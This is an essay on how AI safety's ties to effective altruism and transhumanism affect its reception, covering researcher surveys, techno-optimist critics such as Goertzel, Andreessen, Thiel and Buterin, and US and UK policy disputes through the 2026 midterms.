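Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about why the field does so little research with human participants. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than those in governance or the social sciences. Respondents rated lack of time and lack of money as the biggest obstacles to research with human participants, and damage to one's career as among the smallest. One interviewee thought the main difficulty was finding the right people.

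Reputation mattered to some interviewees. A theorist said she avoided human studies because colleagues would take her for someone doing "'woman' research". Another interviewee suspected the safety community of being prejudiced against traditional academia. Bo and colleagues were not asking about transhumanism or effective altruism. Most of their participants came through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so people in either field who want nothing to do with the other are probably missing.

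*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the study that deals most directly with the field's culture. They examined the web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions through which people enter the field, and argued that these make up one community in which ideas from effective altruism and longtermism shape what counts as knowledge. Bo and colleagues list it among the works that criticise the field's ties to these movements for producing uniform opinions and excluding outsiders. An ethnography can show how a group comes to rely on its own members' judgement, but not what a computer scientist outside the group would think of the same research if the field cut its ties to effective altruism.

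Differing standards of evidence, unrelated to any movement, may also explain the distance between safety researchers and other AI researchers. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, for which a good average score is enough, while safety researchers try to show that a system will never do something, for which a good average is nearly worthless. A reviewer used to benchmarks may find a safety paper unconvincing for that reason alone. Navaie also checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. This is a very small sample, assessed by one person, but if the pattern holds, sceptics have a fair complaint that safety researchers could answer by checking one another's work.

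### The experiment nobody has run

None of these surveys, and apparently no other survey of AI researchers, has randomly varied a safety author's affiliation while keeping the argument the same. Without such a test, no comparison can separate how researchers respond to the author from how they respond to the argument.

The nearest thing to such a test came almost by accident in 2022, when Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, sent out invitations under different names and logos: Oxford, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, AI Impacts, or none. In a footnote to the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace reports that all the combinations of logos got response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. Among the named affiliations, Oxford alone did especially well, and Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly. Grace attributes this to noise, but the same pattern would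 appear if the institute's name discouraged people from responding.

The result is quite likely noise, because Grace was trying to raise the response rate, sent small batches, and changed other parts of the invitation along the way. Detecting a fall in the response rate from 8% to 6% would have taken about 2,500 invitations of each kind, and the whole 2022 survey went to only about 4,300 people. Agreeing to fill in a questionnaire is also a much smaller favour than taking an argument seriously.

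A proper test would give researchers the same short argument under different names and ask whether they found it convincing, or whether they would read the full paper. Suppose 50% approve when it comes from a university and 40% when it comes from a transhumanist organisation. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² = 384 people.

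The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and the middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance. A slightly more careful formula gives about 390 people per group. That makes 780 people for two groups, seven times Field's whole sample, and at a 15% response rate it means writing to 5,200 researchers. With the 22 or so people who read each of Field's texts, an experimenter could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall from 50% to 14%. Detecting a smaller penalty, from 50% to 45%, would take about 1,560 people in each group.

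The experimenter would need a separate group of participants for each movement, because a result for an effective altruist funder can't be assumed to hold for a transhumanist society or an e/acc group. One version should list no affiliation, because otherwise a gap between the university and transhumanist versions might only mean that people like universities. Four versions would need about 1,560 people, and somewhat more to allow for the extra comparisons.

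That is feasible, since the 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents and already gave different random groups different wordings of the same question.

Testing whether a label hurts some claims more than others would be harder. For example, identifying the author as a transhumanist might hurt a paper about extinction but not one about noisy data. A researcher deciding whether to drop the label or change the subject would need to know this. The test would need four groups, one for each combination of two labels and two claims. Detecting a 10-point difference between the label's effects on the two claims would take about 3,100 people, more than have answered any single AI Impacts survey.

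## Why did techno-optimists break with AI safety, and did that help it?

Techno-optimists created some of the distance between themselves and AI safety researchers. Some prominent optimists broke with the researchers, and a few became openly hostile. In one way, an attack is better evidence than a change of name, because nobody can suspect safety researchers of arranging it to improve their image. The attackers were also transhumanists and techno-optimists in the strict sense, so there is no need to use effective altruism as a proxy for them here.

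### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

An early break came from inside the Singularity Institute's circle. In October 2010 Ben Goertzel, who chaired the main transhumanist association, wrote a blog post criticising what he called the institute's "Scary Idea". IEET, a transhumanist think tank, republished it. Two years earlier the institute and Goertzel's company had paid to start OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. Goertzel had held the title of director of research at the institute and was still one of its advisers. He wrote the post because people influenced by the institute had filled the comments on an earlier post with hopes that OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. One of them compared going ahead without being certain of safety to committing the Holocaust.

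Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progress towards advanced AGI, without a design that someone can prove to be safe, is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but not that this was likely. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and hadn't found the argument set out clearly, so he reconstructed it from four premises:

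1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift towards something that has no respect for them.
3. An AGI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to have a "hard takeoff", improving itself so fast that people have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably friendly design will very probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

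Goertzel thought the first premise plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sympathy for others. He rejected the second because human values have always changed and already take many forms. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but only expected one after a system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he thought progress to that level would be fairly gradual. He had no strong sense of how probable the fourth premise was.

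Goertzel's uncertainty about the fourth premise is compatible with a lot of danger. If a reader thinks a hard takeoff has a 50% chance of happening, and a 50% chance of ending badly if it does, the chance of disaster is 25%. Goertzel would be right that this isn't "highly likely", as he defined the claim, but a 25% chance of extinction would still be a strong reason for caution.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could meet the institute's standard of proof. A mathematical proof applies to a real machine only if its assumptions about physics hold, and nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a precise goal. He had sketched a design that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He proposed building simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics by experiment. People could then decide together what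 to do next, which might be to pause.

One LessWrong reader replied that Goertzel had misstated the second premise. The reader said the main worry was that giving a machine even roughly human values is hard, and that programmers underestimate how hard. Another reader questioned Goertzel's statement that Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil also rejected the Scary Idea, since Bostrom had warned people not to assume that superintelligence would resemble earlier technologies. In January 2012 the institute's director, Muehlhauser, took up the dispute with Goertzel in a written exchange, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. Muehlhauser began with what they agreed on, including that involuntary death is bad and avoidable with the right technology, and that people can enhance themselves by merging with machines. The director therefore still shared transhumanist views with Goertzel less than a year before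 the institute sold its name.

Much of the safety field later adopted something like Goertzel's method, which did not require accepting his view of the odds. "Concrete Problems" recommended experiments on existing kinds of systems, and many safety researchers now work that way.

### Effective accelerationism and the manifesto

Goertzel joked at the end of his post that if going ahead with AGI was like the Holocaust, then holding back a beneficial AGI because of speculative fears was "killing my grandma". Effective accelerationists (e/acc) later made the same argument seriously. Their movement, whose name is a play on "effective altruism", began on Twitter in 2022 around pseudonymous accounts such as "bayeslord" and "Beff Jezos", later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Its members believe that technological progress brings enormous benefits, that delaying it therefore causes deaths,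 and that markets will steer the technology better than regulators or a handful of cautious companies. Yudkowsky held a similar position in 1999, so the founders of e/acc were attacking people who had once shared much of their outlook.

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He argues that technology is the only source of growth that can last forever, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. In his account, markets spread the gains, and technology and markets together form what the philosopher Nick Land called the "techno-capital machine". Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, and he infers that any slowing of AI leads to deaths. He describes deaths that AI would have prevented, had its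 development not been blocked, as "a form of murder".

The argument depends on faster AI saving more people than it kills, which safety researchers dispute. Andreessen puts "existential risk" first in a list of names for a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology and life, but he doesn't discuss how an AI system might escape control. The same list includes "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he also says that people "captured" by those ideas are suffering from resentment. Beff Jezos and bayeslord appear near the top of his list of "patron saints", which also includes Ray Kurzweil.

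Responses to the manifesto were mixed, with Robin Hanson among the more favourable and the columnist Ezra Klein among the more critical. Fortune (2023) described it as a defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism, largely concerned with "bashing Andreessen's ideological opponents". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that the passage on saving lives would have made a powerful case for speed if Andreessen had stopped there and left out the enemies. His firm still seems to stand by the manifesto. In January 2026 it reissued a podcast episode on the subject, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), and praised the manifesto for challenging a pessimistic narrative.

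### Thiel changes sides

Peter Thiel's break is the most striking because he was an early funder of the Singularity Institute. He explained it in a talk at the Oxford Union, which a blogger transcribed in *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). Thiel said that around 2003, people at the institute thought AI was somewhat dangerous but wanted faster progress. When he got back in touch by 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard. He said the group had become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp" and felt it had moved "from transhumanism to Luddite". As confirmation, he read out an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky announced that humanity would not solve alignment and should aim to die with more dignity. Yudkowsky published the post on April Fools' Day, but his pessimism was evidently real.

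Thiel is right about which way the institute moved, though its 2004 policy on existential risk suggests that its early years were less carefree than he implies. He objected to the institute's conclusions and didn't mention its change of name, which happened two years before the date he gave.

In September 2025 Thiel went much further in four private lectures in San Francisco. According to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), which drew on the *Washington Post*'s report of leaked recordings, he said the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky. He called such people "legionnaires of the Antichrist". In a statement included in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, Yudkowsky replied that authorities from several Christian denominations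 had found these views incompatible with conventional Christian belief.

Thiel's theology rests on a political argument. He thinks that people in a society without growth end up fighting over what there is, and that fear of catastrophe gives governments an excuse to build a single world authority. He sees AI as almost the only technology still advancing, so he thinks a global agreement to slow it would bring both stagnation and tyranny. He also expects less from AI than safety researchers do, and has compared its likely effect to that of the internet in the late 1990s. If AI is no more powerful than that, an international treaty to restrain it would do more harm than good. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about how powerful AI will become.

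Thiel and Sam Wolfe have since published the theory. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, they argue that safety researchers are unwittingly building the treaties and regulations that a future tyrant would need. Thiel has reportedly extended the charge to Pope Leo XIV, who is open to regulating AI. Lichtenberg doesn't think Thiel is insincere, but notes that his description of the Antichrist exactly matches the people who want to regulate Thiel, whose company Palantir sells surveillance software and benefits from light oversight.

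### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Some optimists tried to stay enthusiastic about technology without dismissing the danger from AI. The best-known attempt was Vitalik Buterin's essay "My techno-optimism", published in November 2023. Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agreed with Andreessen that delaying technology usually does great harm, and pointed to a century of rising life expectancy. But he thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it was a new kind of mind that might overtake people. He called his alternative d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

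His test is whether a technology makes it easier to attack people or to defend them. Developers should speed up technologies that favour defence, provided that these don't also hand more power to a central authority. Buterin applied the test in four areas:

| Area | Technology that favours defence |
|---|---|
| Large physical systems | Infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, such as satellite internet in wartime |
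| Biology | Cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics, vaccines that people can make locally |
| Computing, where people can easily agree who is attacking | Secure hardware, better cryptography |
| Information, where they often can't agree | Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users with opposing views approve them |

Buterin admitted that the test gives unclear answers in some cases. Nuclear weapons favour attack, for example, while nuclear power favours neither side. General-purpose AI is even harder to classify, since the same system can help both an attacker and a defender. Buterin also argued from the history of smog and the ozone layer that people can use the next generation of technology to fix the damage done by the last. One reader objected that this assumes a second chance, which a hostile superintelligence might not allow. Buterin's own answer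 to superintelligence was strongly transhumanist. He proposed that people gradually merge with machines, through brain implants and perhaps eventually by uploading their minds.

Buterin acknowledged that effective altruists had already written about the idea behind the test as "differential technology development". He presented it to techno-optimists as a "subspecies of e/acc". He thought this would work because the safety movement's main message to AI developers seemed to be that they should stop, while e/acc's message was that they were already heroes. D/acc's message would be that they should build things, including profitable ones, but choose more carefully what to build.

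Readers from several camps took the essay seriously. Its acknowledgements include Nate Soares of MIRI and Sriram Krishnan, then an investor at Andreessen's firm. The Center for AI Safety called it more nuanced in its newsletter than the positions it answered. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, said he particularly liked it, and introduced his interview with Buterin by advertising a programme for people who wanted to start defensive technology companies. Some accelerationists adopted only the name d/acc. A year later, Vitalik Buterin (2025) mentioned in *d/acc* people who used the label while describing their focus as "OFFENSE".

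The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from safety researchers, who told him that his plan might work if strong AI were fifty years away, but that it could be three years away. In that case, they argued, speeding up good technologies wouldn't be enough, and governments would also have to slow the dangerous ones. In response, he proposed making users, companies that offer AI as a service, and developers legally liable for harm. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. One way to do this would be to build industrial AI chips that stop running unless three international bodies renew permission every week. Buterin was willing to consider a global pause while still calling himself a techno-optimist, which suggests that safety researchers don't have to give up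 that label to argue for caution.

### Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

Dario Amodei had co-written "Concrete Problems" and now ran Anthropic, an AI company that had mostly talked about risk. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what a good future with powerful AI might look like. He began by explaining why he hadn't described one before. He thought talking about risks did more good, because market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, and that an AI company praising AI could look like a propagandist. He also disliked leaders who spoke about the future like prophets, and he wanted to avoid what he called "sci-fi" baggage.

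Amodei was referring to uploaded minds, space exploration and what he called "cyberpunk vibes". He thought this tone made people take claims about AI less seriously, and that the result often read "like a fantasy for a narrow subculture". He stressed that the problem was the tone's unstated assumptions about which futures are desirable, not whether such technologies were possible. He therefore wrote about disease, mental health, poverty, government and work, and said "powerful AI" because he disliked the term AGI.

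Amodei imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and thought that such systems could make major discoveries in biology at ten times the present rate or more. He rejected an overnight singularity because experiments take time and some laws of physics are fixed. But he mostly changed the vocabulary and kept an extraordinary forecast, much as "Concrete Problems" had done for the dangers. His belief that the tone puts people off is an impression from his experience as a communicator, and he gave no data for it.

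The essay seems to have won Amodei little goodwill from accelerationists. A year later, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. A LessWrong reader criticized the essay for assuming that developers have already solved alignment. Amodei returned to the dangers in a 38-page sequel. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that people are about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether they have the maturity to use it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the sequel mildly encouraging about Anthropic and suited to readers who hadn't thought much about the subject but would listen "given the source". Amodei's position as head of a leading AI company gives him an advantage with those readers that few safety researchers have, but it counts against him with people who distrust such companies.

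### Did the hostility help?

Some people who distrust the technology industry suspect that talk of extinction is marketing, since it makes AI companies' products sound powerful. An attack on safety researchers by Andreessen, a leading investor, ought to weaken that suspicion. Suppose a skeptic thinks the researchers are equally likely to be sincere or to be helping the industry sell AI. She thinks the probability that Andreessen would attack them is 60% if they are sincere and 20% if they are helping the industry. After the attack, her estimate that they are sincere should rise to (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%.

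Suppose instead that she thinks large AI companies promote safety rules to shut out smaller rivals. Investors in those rivals would attack the rules whether or not the researchers were sincere, so both probabilities are 60% and her estimate stays at 50%. Andreessen encourages this reading, because he also names "regulatory capture" and "cartels" among his enemies. Even in the favourable case, she has learned only that the researchers mean what they say, not whether AI will kill anyone.

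The press coverage shows some damage to the attackers but little clear gain for their targets. Axios thought Andreessen had hurt his own case, and Lichtenberg thought Thiel's theory served Thiel's interests. A reader could accept both criticisms and still find Yudkowsky's predictions absurd. The attacks may have helped in a smaller way by changing how reporters introduced people. AFP described Yudkowsky as an "AI critic", placed him beside Thunberg, and did not mention that Thiel had once funded his institute. A reader who first encountered him there would have taken him for an opponent of Silicon Valley and had no reason to connect him with transhumanism.

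Nobody appears to have polled people who distrust technology companies on their views of safety researchers before and after these attacks. Even with such polls, it would be hard to separate the effect of the attacks from that of other events, because Andreessen published his manifesto less than a year after ChatGPT came out and a month before OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive. The experiments on radical flanks don't settle the question either, because Simpson and colleagues tested how radicals affect moderates in their own movement, and accelerationists are opponents of AI safety.

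The quarrel did not impress the critics who had thought most about the movements. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, published a commentary calling the two factions branches of one Silicon Valley ideology that leads to authoritarianism. The writer found Buterin's position far more nuanced than either, so a careful statement of beliefs did earn some credit that the public quarrel had not. Critics who use the TESCREAL label still grouped the two camps together. Torres's Truthdig article against Yudkowsky and Soares came out in the same month that Thiel's attack on Yudkowsky became public.

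Torres also has objections that a feud with investors cannot resolve. For example, Brennan recounts Torres's objection to Bostrom's argument that a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction can outweigh the certain deaths of many people alive today. Safety researchers who accept that argument will still accept it even though Andreessen has called existential risk an enemy.

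## Have these associations cost safety advocates influence over policy?

Politicians who attack AI safety advocates seldom mention transhumanism. In Washington, where most of the evidence comes from, they have nearly always targeted the field's ties to effective altruism (EA), so these attacks are only weak evidence of how much influence advocates would lose through a link to techno-optimists.

An attack on safety advocates' associations reduces their influence only if it changes what a government does. A bill has to fail, or a candidate has to lose a post, when the result would have been different if the same people had made the same case without the association. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, but it helps to know what each accuser already wanted and what happened after the attack.

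### Congressional fellows and RAND

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that each of the three senators helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, with AI legislation had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. It also reports that Richard Blumenthal, another influential senator, had a fellow who had come to Congress directly from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for such staff.

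Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately. Lazzaro shared this worry and described the fellowships as Silicon Valley trying to sway officials from the inside. Lazzaro objected to who paid the fellows and never mentioned effective altruism. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised a similar objection to the Horizon Institute, which runs fellowships with Open Philanthropy's money. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to put its staff into Congress. Horizon replied that it has no particular policy goals and doesn't screen applicants for their ideology.

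The charge had some basis. Open Philanthropy isn't an AI company, but its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* notes. An organisation with the same views whose main donor had no such investment would have been easier to defend.

The story didn't stop the fellowships. Years later, the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, was still complaining in *The $43 Billion Machine* that the same funder's fellows worked across Senate offices and federal departments. It also didn't stop President Biden from signing an executive order on AI about two weeks after the story appeared. The order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, which many safety advocates wanted.

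In December Politico reported that staff at RAND, a think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s, had supplied substantial drafts of that section. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had only made initial recommendations for some provisions. According to VentureBeat, Politico also described RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and its senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, as "well-known effective altruists".

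That same month, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up a US AI Safety Institute and considering a grant to RAND. They criticised the agency for a lack of transparency and for failing to announce a competition for its research grants. Their complaint was about procedure, and they could have made it about any favoured applicant. But since both parties signed the letter, it is hard to dismiss as a manoeuvre by opponents of regulation. The institute survived, and the following March Schumer announced that it would receive up to $10 million.

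Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, went much further in a letter to Matheny in September 2024. He argued that Biden's order was a plan to control speech, and that RAND had earlier helped the administration censor social media. As evidence of RAND's motives, he cited its ties to AI companies and $16 million that Open Philanthropy had given it the year before for work on AI risk. Cruz mentioned effective altruism only once, to describe a RAND researcher who had sat on OpenAI's board.

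Some of his evidence was wrong or out of date. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has never been. He also wrote that Matheny was a member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, but Matheny's term had been due to end nine months earlier.

President Trump revoked the order, safety advocates' largest success in Washington, on his first day in office in January 2025. Opponents had spent a year publicising where it came from. But Cruz objected to the government collecting safety reports at all, and that objection would have applied to the same text from any other think tank.

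### The appointment of Paul Christiano

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists at NIST were threatening to resign because they expected the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, to give Paul Christiano a senior post at the new institute. They reportedly feared that his ties to EA and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Few people had better technical credentials than Christiano, who had co-written "Concrete Problems" and helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT.

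The evidence for this revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation", didn't say whether they worked at NIST, and named nobody who planned to leave. One source also complained that the department had rushed the appointment through in secret, which would annoy staff whatever the candidate believed.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the choice, saying Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the work Biden's order had given the institute, including on the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive. They specialise in careful measurement, and the government was asking them to help evaluate hypothetical risks. A scientist could have that worry about anyone from the AI safety field, including someone with no ties to effective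 altruism.

Raimondo appointed Christiano head of AI safety anyway, on 16 April. She named four other members of the leadership team with him and described them all as the best in their fields, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. A week later an opinion piece in The Federalist, *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), called Christiano a leader of the movement that Sam Bankman-Fried had popularised. The writer also opposed the executive order, so would probably have disliked any head of AI safety.

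Christiano's EA connections brought him bad publicity and perhaps made some colleagues unfriendly, but he still got the job. His case is limited evidence that such connections do little harm, because appointments that never happen usually don't make the news, and an official who dropped a candidate over EA connections would have had no reason to announce it. If that has happened often, the public cases understate the harm.

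### Two governments remove "safety" from a name

The British and American governments both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. If effective altruism had made the word "safety" embarrassing, there might be evidence of that in the officials' reasons for the change or in the work they cut.

Britain went first, in February, when its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said he wanted the name to reflect work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was covering elsewhere. He didn't mention effective altruism. According to Fortune (2025), the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained that it had focused on security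 from the start.

Kyle also wrote that danger might come "from the models themselves", as well as from people misusing them, and cited a report led by Yoshua Bengio. A minister who wanted to escape EA's influence would have done roughly the opposite, keeping the work on bias, which EA's critics consider neglected, and dropping the idea that AI systems might act harmfully on their own.

In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to a summary by NIST (2025), the centre would stay inside NIST and be industry's main point of contact with the government for testing commercial AI systems.

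Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the move as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, saw a shift from reducing long-term risk towards speed and global competition. Both could be right, since a centre can keep running the same tests while the officials above it care more about selling the products it tests.

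Lutnick's complaint about censorship is much closer to Cruz's letter than to the reported protest at NIST. For these politicians, "safety" seems to have meant governments and companies deciding what people may say online. If so, the word had a bad association unrelated to EA or transhumanism, which AI safety researchers couldn't have avoided by leaving either movement.

### From "Doomer Industrial Complex" to "Americanism"

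The attacks became more direct in November 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed that Americans distrusted AI because EA billionaires had paid about $1 billion to make them distrust it. He called the organisations involved the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology and culture, which Eva Roytburg (2025) describes in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium, and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, Vitalik Buterin and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. She concluded that the groups were a "top down" creation, not a grassroots movement.

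The money is concentrated, but Sacks also had to show that it had changed public opinion. He pointed out that 83% of people in China think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, as well as in how much effective altruists spend there. Comparing the United States with rich democracies where effective altruists spend little would be a better test.

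Americans' specific worries also count against his argument. If donors had created the distrust, people should worry most about catastrophe, which is what the donors pay to publicise. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs instead. Adelstein sympathises with the movement, but the Philadelphia Inquirer reports a similar finding from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. In the foundation's research, the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. The foundation wants people to worry about existential risk, so it seems unlikely to have invented this result.

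The attacks continued even after Open Philanthropy's spokesperson answered Sacks in language that a techno-optimist could accept. The spokesperson said the organisation believed that scientific progress had "drastically improved human well-being" and that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also carried some unprecedented risks.

In September 2026 several AI company leaders called for slower development because of catastrophic risk. Trump responded by calling such fears a hoax, and officials criticised effective altruism by name. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) lists the main statements. The Pentagon's technology office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *Behind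 the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

The administration argues that the safety worldview would put the United States behind China. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) adds a second motive, fear that a slowdown in AI would hurt the stock market. In Forlini's account, opponents of regulation attack EA to discredit a wider public anxiety before it leads to legislation. The timing supports this account, since officials turned on EA after company leaders asked for a slowdown, even though the movement had held much the same views about AI for years.

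EA is an easy target for a Republican administration. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members leaned left, 75% were white and about 69% were men, with an average age of 32. But EA has critics on the left too. A few weeks after the Pentagon's post, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argued in the *New Republic* that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

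### What the public thinks

The September campaign doesn't appear to have eased public fears about AI. Soon after it began, a Politico poll that Forlini cites found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini suggests that anti-AI sentiment had grown since the attacks started.

One poll can't show that the attacks caused such a rise, or even that they failed. The heads of leading AI companies were issuing public warnings in the same weeks, which may have frightened people more than the Pentagon reassured them. Without the attacks, the figure might have been 70% or 60%. The poll also fits Seismic's finding, because someone can think there is a moderate risk of extinction and still worry more about losing a job.

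Very little of this shows what people think of effective altruists. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch the movement, cites *The Economist* for the claim that most people who know the movement's principles support it. But people who choose to learn about a charitable movement are more likely than others to approve of it. If one adult in ten knows the principles and 60% of those approve, they make up 6% of adults, and the other 90% may have first heard of effective altruism from the Pentagon.

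News coverage probably doesn't help safety advocates. News articles by Scribner, Roytburg and VentureBeat all mention Bankman-Fried when they introduce effective altruism (EA), as does an opinion piece in The Federalist. These four pieces aren't a representative sample, but a reader who knew EA only from them would associate it with charitable giving, concern about AI, and a famous former supporter who went to prison. Scribner's Axios article also calls EA an "obscure philosophy", which suggests that Axios didn't expect its readers to know the term. Voters who haven't heard of EA can't hold it against a safety bill until someone explains the connection.

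### Campaign money and the midterms

In late 2025 Leading the Future, the AI industry's new political committee, had $100 million to spend. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored a bill on AI safety standards and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. The committee's spokesperson, Josh Vlasto, portrayed Bores to voters as a tool of the effective altruism movement.

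Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had failed. Bores had been far from the front of a crowded field, and being a rich industry's first enemy raised his profile. He told Weigel that the committee seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman". A few days later, the committee's nonprofit arm began running advertisements with broader appeal, about protecting children, jobs and intellectual property. Weigel was writing many months before the primary, so his article shows that the attack brought Bores attention but not that it won him votes.

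Safety advocates had money too, though less of it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group run by Republican and Democratic strategists that supports AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic explained the gift by citing a poll in which 69% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The gift also gave opponents a new argument. By April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump were accusing "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic over its rivals.

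Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. Strong AI legislation had become much more likely, it said, although Trump would still have to sign it. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* described AI as a newly prominent issue and said candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

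These results don't support the idea that the EA label was ruining safety advocates' chances, but they don't refute it either, because a committee's record depends heavily on which candidates it picks. Suppose a group backs 20 candidates who each have a 90% chance of winning without its help. On average 18 of them will win, a 90% success rate, even if the group's advertisements change nobody's vote. In a year when one party wins easily, a group that backed more of that party's candidates will also have a better record, whatever voters think about AI.

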